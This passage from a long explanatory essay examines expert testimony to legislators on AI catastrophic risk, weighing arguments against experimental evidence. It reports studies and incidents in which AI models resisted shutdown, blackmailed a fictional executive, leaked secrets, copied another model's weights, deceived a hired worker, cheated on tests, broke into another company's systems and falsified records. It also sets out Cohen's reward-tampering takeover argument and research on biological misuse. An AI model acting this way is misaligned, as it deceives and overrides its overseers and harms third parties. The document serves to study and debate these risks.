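In another formal argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. They then constructed unfamiliar situations in which a system with most of these goals would avoid being shut down. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because models apply what they have learned to new cases; for example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. His description fits how language models usually behave, but the Go programs that Russell's group studied had also learned general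 lessons, and they still failed in a situation nobody had expected.

Hinton put the self-preservation idea to a wider public just after he briefed senators in September 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton gave *The Atlantic* the example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Hinton said a moderately intelligent system would decide to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

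With this example, Hinton gave up the simplest form of the King Midas story, in which a brilliant machine takes an instruction absurdly literally. He still worried that a system might protect its own survival in order to carry out its task, and that it might take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". He called such intermediate aims subgoals, since the system derives them from the goal it was given. Greater intelligence in AI systems would make people safer only if the systems' main concern were human well-being, but at present, he said, "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

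### What the experiments found

When Bengio testified, he had no experiment on self-preservation to cite. The best-known one, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, came two years later. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of "Alex", an agent that handled a fictional company's email. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. Alex then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had the opposite aims. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

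The researchers then removed parts of the set-up to see what caused the behaviour. In one version, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails described the new system as a better performer with the same priorities. In a different scenario, set at a military contractor, Alex's goal conflicted with the company's new direction, but Alex was not at risk of being replaced. A competitor asked Alex for secret blueprints. The table gives the results for six models, with 100 trials in each case.

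| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Blackmail: threat of replacement only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. GPT-4.1 behaved much as Bengio's argument implies, resorting to blackmail only when replacement endangered a goal. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of trials even when a better system with the same priorities was about to take over, so being switched off would not have harmed its goal. Some models distrusted the description of the replacement, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a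 desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

The rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the honest alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable, and repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more. The models may also have been playing along with an obvious test. To check this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. That counts against the idea that it was only playing along, although a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced its answer.

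Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested resistance to shutdown more directly, in a study that Thorstad examines. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other" instruction.

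A team at Google DeepMind then explained to three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance stopped. It did not return when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the original behaviour, and that the results from most of the 13 models are evidence against widespread resistance. He also notes that completing a few more maths problems would have caused no harm.

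The experiment is nevertheless close to Bengio's argument, which doesn't depend on an AI wanting to survive for its own sake. The models had a task that shutdown would interrupt, and some of them acted to prevent the shutdown. Clear instructions worked because they changed what the models were trying to do, much as a penalty for disobedience changes the sum in the example. This is reassuring as long as developers can think of the right instruction beforehand and models keep giving it priority. In Anthropic's tests, directly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% only to 37%.

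Prompt wording can also reduce sabotage. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that sabotage for self-preservation fell almost to zero when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Businesses' real prompts hardly ever contained such language. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Elstner reports that scheming was near zero in four realistic settings without special prompting. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting.

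Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz got a very different result that spring, using prompts that didn't stress any goal. They asked models to grade another AI model's work or manage its files, when doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of working well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's parameters to another server in up to 97% of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

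*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes this as the pursuit of an unassigned goal that overrides the user's. If so, it supports the claim that AI may pursue goals nobody intended, but not in the way Bengio describes, because saving the other model did not help with the task and usually spoiled it. Russell's imitation argument fits better. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may copy a human instinct to protect others, possibly learned from text. They also listed role-play and an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training as possible explanations, but Dawn Song, who led the work, said her team did not know the cause.

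Anthropic reached a similar explanation for the blackmail, which it now believes came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Russell had expected models to absorb the goals of human writers, whereas on Anthropic's account Claude absorbed the goals of the machines those writers had invented. This makes the problem look easier to fix, since a company can train on different text. Anthropic did so, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, The Next Web (2026) reported.

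A score of zero for misbehavior is weaker evidence when the test is already known than when it is new. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would get another model shut down, called it "unethical", and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recount in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic found the blackmail problem while training Claude 4, the first family of models it assessed for alignment during training. Two months after that paper appeared, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Bengio had warned of roughly this pattern, in which developers fix each loophole after they find it, although here they found the failures in tests and nobody was hurt.

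In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside simulations. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July had a real victim, and Hinton cited it in his September interview. OpenAI had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but nobody had asked them to attack another company or hide what they were doing. The break-in is better evidence for the premise than the blackmail tests, because no researcher had set up the task so that the agents could succeed only by attacking an outside company.

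## A formal argument told to the House of Commons in 2023

When Cohen and Osborne spoke to the House of Commons in January 2023, nobody had yet run the blackmail and shutdown experiments, and the break-in at Hugging Face was more than three years away, so they had to argue from theory. A few months earlier, they and Marcus Hutter of DeepMind had published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* in *AI Magazine*. The paper sets out conditions under which an advanced AI system trained with rewards would probably cause human extinction. The committee heard this conclusion but very little of the reasoning behind it.

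### The box and the camera

The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns which actions bring more of it. Designers hope that an agent rewarded only for doing what people want will learn to do what people want. The researchers explained why they doubt this in an article for general readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagined a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

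Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number that reaches the camera. The two have always matched, so the agent cannot tell from past data which explanation is right. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then gets a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which rules out the first explanation. From then on, the agent tries to control what reaches the camera.

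The experiment can be worth trying even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera explanation a 1% chance, and it loses one day's reward by running the experiment. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can collect 1 instead of 0.6 every day afterward. Over 1,000 days, that adds up to an extra 400, so with a 1% chance the expected gain is 4, which is more than the 0.6 lost. An agent that looked only one day beyond the experiment would expect to gain 0.004 and would not run it. Cohen therefore considers short-sighted agents a possible route to safety.

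The problem comes from the agent's ability to interfere with its reward signal, so better rewards would not solve it. The box in the example always gives an accurate measure of how good the world is, so the objective is not misspecified as King Midas's was.

The researchers expect the agent to do more than stare at a piece of paper, which would be harmless, because its goal is for the camera to see a 1 forever. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that risk a little. The agent has no other goal, so it would use any amount of energy to raise the camera's chance of survival from 99.99% to 99.999%. People need energy too, for instance to grow food, and they would have none left if the agent could win the competition for it.

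### The six assumptions

Cohen restated the paper's assumptions in an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. The agent can think up explanations of how its surroundings work at least as well as a person can.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the explanation that its goal is the physical signal.
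4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough ways to act can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would want to control its reward, and the last two imply that this would be catastrophic. Of the first four, the third matters most. Cohen accepts that an agent that had only ever seen chessboards would probably believe that reward comes from winning at chess. To believe otherwise, it would have to imagine a whole planet with a computer on it that simulates the games. He expects economically useful agents to be different because they have to deal with the real world, which contains computers and cameras.

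The argument also depends heavily on the fifth assumption, which goes from "nobody can rule this out" to "this is probably possible". That is a big step when the claim is about taking control of the world's energy. The sixth assumption adds less, because Cohen defines dangerously advanced AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. The argument therefore has no bearing on when such AI will exist. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to threaten humanity's survival, except by helping to create something more advanced.

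Cohen's essay also gives his personal estimates of the chances of different ways people might survive, deliberately erring towards optimism. He gave a 20% chance that governments would ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban, and 28% that a smaller group would stop everyone else through surveillance or force. He added 3% for almost nobody building such agents carelessly, and 10% for all the carelessly built ones happening to break one of the argument's assumptions. These total 61%, leaving at least a 39% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070.

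### Objections to the paper

In a 2022 blog post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejected the idea that a system trained with rewards will want reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but the finished system need not value reward or even think about it. Similarly, people learn partly through dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward, but few set out to maximise their dopamine.

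Cohen replied to this objection with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces the score and then do that, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. Once it has found that this works, he argued, it would at least consider doing the same elsewhere. He also rejected the comparison with people, because many human desires are innate and do not come from past rewards.

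The video game example shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that it would choose the reward signal over a task it had already learned to care about. Cohen's argument gets some support from recent evidence that capable systems sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the work, since some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had cheated on OpenAI's tests. But cheating on a test is much less extreme than guarding the score forever against all of humanity.

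Cohen himself found a gap in the paper's argument. An agent that knows it has stopped receiving rewards cannot run the experiment with the piece of paper, so the argument must also assume that a test is possible. He treated this as part of the fourth assumption, reasoning that an impossible experiment has an infinite cost. The exception could apply to many language models, since their parameters usually stop changing before the public uses them. But Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning, and the exception would not apply to those.

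Other researchers have looked for designs that remove the incentive. In one design from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Cohen's co-author Hutter had earlier written with Tom Everitt and others, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Cohen answered that the agent could instead fake the information going into the function, as it does with the piece of paper. He said the researchers' remedy for this requires a complete model of the agent's environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

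Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because people cannot write down everything they care about. They acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective. As in Cohen's paper, the conclusion about catastrophe applies only above a level of capability that no existing system has reached.

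### What the committee heard

Cohen, then a doctoral student, testified in person, and Osborne joined by video. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) contains 54 questions to them. The first 27 were mostly about definitions, bias, policing, jobs and medicine.

Osborne told the first animal story in reply to a question about bias. In Paris in 1908, a dog received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. It then began rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in. Osborne said that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". The dog's reward was badly chosen, and its owner could have fixed the problem by no longer giving it steak for rescues.

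The paper's argument came up at question 28, when Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked about the risks that AI poses to people in everyday life. Cohen replied that superhuman AI brought a different class of risk, which was that "it could kill everyone". He said that a dog that gets treats for good behaviour will learn to behave well, but will help itself if it finds the treat cupboard. Someone who took a bag of treats into the woods to train a bear would probably lose the bag. Cohen argued that an AI much smarter than people would likewise take over its own feedback, then put as much energy as it could into keeping control, "and that would leave us without any energy for ourselves".

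The comparison to a bear conveys the paper's conclusion vividly and correctly suggests that training may work only while the trainer is stronger. But a bear wants food before anyone tries to train it. The comparison therefore assumes that a machine would want its reward, which Turner disputes, and no member of the committee asked why it would.

| Assumption | In the oral evidence | What the witnesses said |
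|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level ability to explain its surroundings | Implied | Cohen defined superhuman AI as better than people at "pretty much any task" |
| 2. Rational about what to learn | Dropped | Nothing about how an agent weighs up learning |
| 3. No strong bias against the signal explanation | Implied | The dog and the bear already want treats |
| 4. Cheap experiments | Dropped | Nothing about testing two explanations |
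| 5. What nobody can rule out is probably possible | Implied | Cohen saw no limits to AI's understanding beyond physical ones |
| 6. Advanced agents beat weaker opponents | Kept | Cohen said AI could outfox people in geopolitics as it does in games |

Cohen also weakened the claim. When the paper came out, he tweeted that under its conditions a catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely", according to Futurism's *We're Doomed*. He told the committee that it "could" happen and left out most of the conditions. That claim is easier to defend but gives legislators less to test. He could have kept the conditions and still been brief. On his profile page, Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen*, he says in two sentences that "without special design choices" advanced agents that plan over the long term are likely to tamper with their feedback, and that this would probably end biological life.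 This version is more accurate than the bear analogy, but few people outside the field would follow it.

Two Conservatives, Stephen Metcalfe and Aaron Bell, asked the toughest questions. Metcalfe called the scenario a "Terminator" plot and asked whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen said they could today, but that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion and might copy itself to another machine first. Metcalfe called this unrealistic and changed the subject.

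Bell said the pair's written evidence used words such as "catastrophic" and "existential risk", and asked how this differed from the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would accidentally end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at the CERN worry and dismissed it, while closer study of AI had confirmed the concern. Bell's question gave Cohen a chance to explain the assumptions, but he reported only the conclusion and made researchers sound more united than they were.

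Bell then doubted that global regulation could work. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that killed everyone when pressed. If everyone understood what it did, he said, nobody would race to reach it. In his essay, Cohen was much less hopeful and put the chance of an effective ban at 20%. The two views are compatible because the Mars example assumes that everyone already agrees about the danger, but the committee did not hear the 20% estimate.

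In an argument that does not depend on the paper, Osborne also said that AI was in a "massive" arms race, both between the United States and China and among technology companies. Google, for example, had publicly said it would reconsider how much risk it accepted when releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI. Osborne thought the bleak scenario was realistic, since AI might endanger people as people had endangered the dodo, but hoped that countries could control AI as they had controlled nuclear weapons. An arms race makes it more likely that someone will build a dangerous agent, but it is not evidence that the agent would seize its reward.

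The witnesses also proposed two different targets for regulation. Osborne first recommended rules for each application of AI, which the chair, Greg Clark, called "a very important steer". Cohen later said that AI was "the wrong concept" and that the law should target agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Systems that only predict, or that imitate people, could stay legal. His essay adds that companies turn language models into chatbots partly by training them with rewards, which can give a harmless imitator an incentive to seek power unless developers keep it close to its original behaviour. He left this out here, so members who had been asking about ChatGPT could easily have concluded that it was among the safe systems.

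### The press and the committee's reports

Accounts of the session emphasized different parts of it. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* led with Osborne's point about companies abandoning safeguards. *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, opened with the warning that AI could "kill everyone", although Cohen had said this only of superhuman AI. Osborne's college, Exeter College, Oxford, highlighted the "simple and amusing animal analogies".

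In August 2023 the committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. The report listed twelve challenges, beginning with bias and ending with the "Existential challenge". The committee wrote that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and that if this was possible, governance needed to "provide protections for national security". The report quoted the remark about the Mars button and cited Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons, but left out the treats and the argument about reward. It also cited opposing views from a journalist, who said that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is", and a Meta executive, who feared that talk of AGI would crowd out other discussions.

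These two replies do not address the paper's assumptions, and neither does the committee's conclusion that AI does not create "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Cohen's argument does not require sentience, and AI agents now take many decisions without human input. The committee also quoted Osborne's remark that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence" as evidence of AI's limits. It was not convinced that a pause in AI development was achievable, but it called for a tightly focused AI bill.

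The government responded that November, and the final report followed on 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. A general election was coming, so the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its recommendations to whoever won. *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's notice announcing the report, endorsed the existing approach, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own sector. That approach is close to what Osborne had first recommended, but it does not suit Cohen's proposal to restrict one kind of algorithm in every sector.

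## How software could cause mass harm

Legislators ask how an AI system that pursues an unintended goal could hurt anyone if it is only a program on a computer. In his written statement of July 2023, Bengio called this one of the most relevant points in the debate. He replied that computers had existed for decades, but AI systems had only recently gained enough "common sense" to operate in the real world. Earlier in the statement, he had described three ways AI could do major harm.

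### Bengio's three scenarios

In the first scenario, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, which Bengio thought was already possible. Software that helps chemists design a medicine can also help someone design a poison, and a model that writes useful programs can also write computer viruses. Few people had the expertise for such attacks before AI, but AI could enable many more to carry them out. In the most extreme version, an autonomous system would do much of the work itself, ordering biological materials online and hiring people who might not realise what they were helping to make.

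His example of an unwitting helper came from a pre-release test of GPT-4. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved it. Researchers had given the model a lot of help, so the test is evidence that a model can deceive a hired person, but not that it can organise a plot.

The second scenario is an accident with AI that people use as a tool. Bengio gave the everyday example of a loan system that discriminates against people of colour because its training data was biased, and the catastrophic example of a military system that gives subtly wrong advice during a nuclear crisis to officers who tend to follow the computer. A similar error occurred without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav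 Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. A faulty system and an officer who trusted it could cause an accident of this kind even if the AI were not superhuman and had no goals of its own.

The third scenario is loss of control, in which an AI system resists being turned off. Bengio thought this could emerge "in as little as a few years". The legislators' question is hardest to answer for this scenario because the AI would have to acquire its own means of doing damage, whereas the attacker or army in the other two already has some.

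Bengio stressed that people play a critical part in all three scenarios, as attackers, careless developers or targets of manipulation, which gives governments something to regulate. He proposed limiting what AI systems can affect, since a system that controls weapons can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating. He also proposed tying every social media and email account to someone who had registered in person with identification, so that an AI system could not quickly take over large numbers of accounts.

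### Acting without a robot body

Russell argued that an AI needs neither a body nor built-in weapons to have "an enormous negative impact", because AI systems could already send email, post on social media, buy goods and services online, and hire people to carry out any task. He expected fully automated online companies to appear soon, for instance in trading or lending, and to expand gradually into the physical world through people and firms acting for them.

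Russell's list shows that AI has ways to act, and a senator can easily confirm that software can send an email or place an order. But anyone with a laptop and a credit card can do the same, and hardly any of them cause a catastrophe, so Russell still needed a reason to think AI would use these abilities to greater effect than people do. One reason is scale. When the senators asked about elections, he said that AI could write disinformation tailored to one person, and then do it "for a million people before lunch". Another is that large-scale harm has never depended much on physical strength, as dictators have killed millions of people mostly by giving orders.

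Bengio asked senators to imagine a computer with superhuman abilities, including in programming and cybersecurity, that had internet access and a bank account. He asked whether it would be impossible for this AI to break into other computers and copy itself so that it was harder to shut down, to earn money through fraud or trading, or to get help by persuading people, paying them or recruiting organised criminals. He also asked whether it could manipulate elections or design biological and chemical weapons. He concluded that safety required "strong guarantees" that all this was impossible, and that such guarantees were hard to get.

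With these questions, Bengio shifted the burden of proof from those who predict a catastrophe to those who call AI safe, who would have to show that every route to harm is closed. This has some logic, because an AI would need only one route to work. If it has five independent routes and a 95% chance of failing at each, it will fail at all five only about 77% of the time.

Bengio's questions don't help a listener judge whether "not impossible" means a 5% chance or one in a million. His premise that the AI is better at hacking than the people defending a network also largely implies that it could break in. The questions give a senator who doubts that such an AI is coming no new reason to expect one, and they don't show that it would try to do any of these things. They also leave out defenders who have powerful AI of their own, although Bengio elsewhere urged governments to develop such countermeasures.

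Russell argued that it is normal for makers to bear the burden of proving safety. Companies that sell aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors or even sandwiches must show that their products meet safety rules, and if an AI company could not do this, he wrote, "so be it". But these industries do not have to prove that harm is impossible. Russell recalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing that designers of nuclear plants once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the figure is now 10 million. Engineers can try to meet a standard like that, but Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a rule for AI that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence.

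Bengio's questions are therefore fair to ask a company that is about to give a particular system internet access and a bank account, but they are much weaker as evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The first question now has a partial answer that does not depend on imagining superhuman AI, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another company's computers.

### Amodei's warning about biology

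In his oral statement, Amodei told senators that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and he said this was one of the things keeping the country safe. AI could already supply some of that knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". He said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, it could supply all of it unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

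In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) based what he called a "straightforward extrapolation" on three factors that, multiplied together, roughly determine the power of an AI system. The number of chips used for training was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

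Even a precise figure would not show when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as guiding someone through difficult laboratory work. The starting point of the extrapolation was also hard to check, because Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He had a good reason, since the details might help an attacker, but the public had to trust a company's account of its own research.

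### Why misuse is easier to present

Legislators already know what a biological attack is. In 2001, letters containing anthrax, two of them addressed to senators, killed five people. A witness who warns about misuse also doesn't have to explain why an AI would cause harm, because the attacker has the motive. In his written statement, Amodei gave another reason to focus on misuse. He thought the risk to humanity as a whole was "at least potentially real", but so abstract and distant that it was hard to make policy about. He suggested approaching it indirectly, by first dealing with more imminent risks "that serve as practice".

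Misuse also raised practical questions that senators could address in legislation. Blumenthal said Anthropic had used biosecurity experts as testers, while he believed another company had used graduate students, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for the job. Amodei was less specific about AI that could copy itself without human help, saying only that the risk would come at "some unspecified period after that". He told Blumenthal that AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn chatbots into agents, was "not particularly effective", though he thought it showed where the technology was going.

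The concrete example shaped how the senators understood the more abstract danger. Blumenthal said the witnesses all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and that they had described it in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. He imagined an AI that would "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or decide to poison Washington's water supply. But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing AI. He replied that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much, and Bengio repeated that his own estimate extended to a couple of decades.

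Some press coverage also combined the two. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added in its headline that this risk "could cause human extinction". Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentioned only weapons in its headline, but its first sentence also described AI as close to overtaking human intelligence.

Confusing the two dangers matters because they call for partly different remedies. Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the supply of chips and models, which would keep the United States ahead and keep the technology away from "bad actors". This would do little about a system its American developer could not control. His second recommendation, mandatory testing, could cover both dangers, since he wanted the tests to include checking whether a system could escape control.

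### The evidence the scientists cited

Bengio and Russell both cited published research. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which Bengio linked twice, distinguishes language models from specialised design software. Language models could give more people access to existing knowledge, while design software could help experts create something new. Russell cited one study of each kind of system.

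*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without scientific training, in three groups of three or four people including instructors, asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. They answered most questions freely and refused none of one group's questions.

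Russell quoted these results at length and called them disturbing, but he left out the study's limits. Soice and colleagues described the work as a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. Every group used chatbots, so the exercise could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine alone, and nobody tried any laboratory work. The researchers wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide non-experts to a pandemic, although they blamed this more on gaps in public knowledge about viruses than on the chatbots. Bengio described non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into advice on how to "design" pandemic pathogens, but the students had mostly asked about known viruses.

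Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, conducted the study of design software after a Swiss arms control conference invited one of its scientists to speak about how others might misuse the company's technology. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, a 2015 Mac produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new substances.

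Russell changed the meaning of his quotation from this study by shortening it. Without the words he cut, the sentence appears to say that the software predicted all 40,000 molecules to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. That cannot be right, because the 40,000 included known chemical weapons. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software rated thousands of them as more toxic than one well-known nerve agent.

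The software's results were also only predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment showed how easily researchers could redirect the software, but not how dangerous its results were. Brackmann and colleagues called the drug-discovery study a wake-up call but thought an attacker would find older chemical weapons easier to make than new ones. Some of them worked for the laboratory that helped run the conference, and one, Cédric Invernizzi, had also co-written the study.

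### What later tests found

Neither study had tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other half to use the internet alone. Nobody received any instruction except in safety and how to use AI.

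The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with what a group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

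Five people succeeded without AI and four with it, which is not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost some faith in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have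 helped them.

This trial is the best available test of Amodei's forecast, because it began just before his two-to-three-year window opened. The models did not supply all the missing pieces for beginners, even though the researchers used models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. But the window stayed open for almost another year, and newer models have since replaced those in the trial. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In one respect, though, the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory.

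AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A trial of novices could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

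Companies have had to decide what to do before such questions are settled. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not established that the model would. This was close to the standard Bengio had proposed, which put the burden of proof on the maker. A month later, participants in the trial used models from the same family with little success.

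Another developer, Reflection, reached a more reassuring conclusion about a newer model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). In its trial, novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Assessors judged the plans against 14 criteria, but nobody tried them in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. It also acknowledged that the sample was small and that one result was an outlier, so the trial is weak evidence for ruling out such help. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

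## The claim that people might not notice or stop it

Even an AI system with bad goals and the means to do harm would not cause a catastrophe if people noticed and stopped it in time. In 2023, witnesses spent little of their testimony on why people might fail to do this. Russell mentioned deliberate deception only in passing, writing that more intelligent systems could, if necessary, "deceive humans about their intentions". He was more concerned that nobody could tell what goals a language model had. But in September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that had broken into another company's computers and falsified records of their own actions.

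### Russell's argument from opacity

Russell called trained networks black boxes because nobody can tell from their parameters how they work. He concluded that "we have no idea what internal goals they have acquired" or how they may be pursuing them.

Opacity matters because engineers who cannot read a model's goals have to judge it by its behaviour, which they see only in the situations they think to test. Russell cited research on altered images, hidden backdoors and the game of Go, in which systems did well in ordinary tests but failed in unusual situations. Opacity is not evidence that a model has goals, or that its goals are bad.

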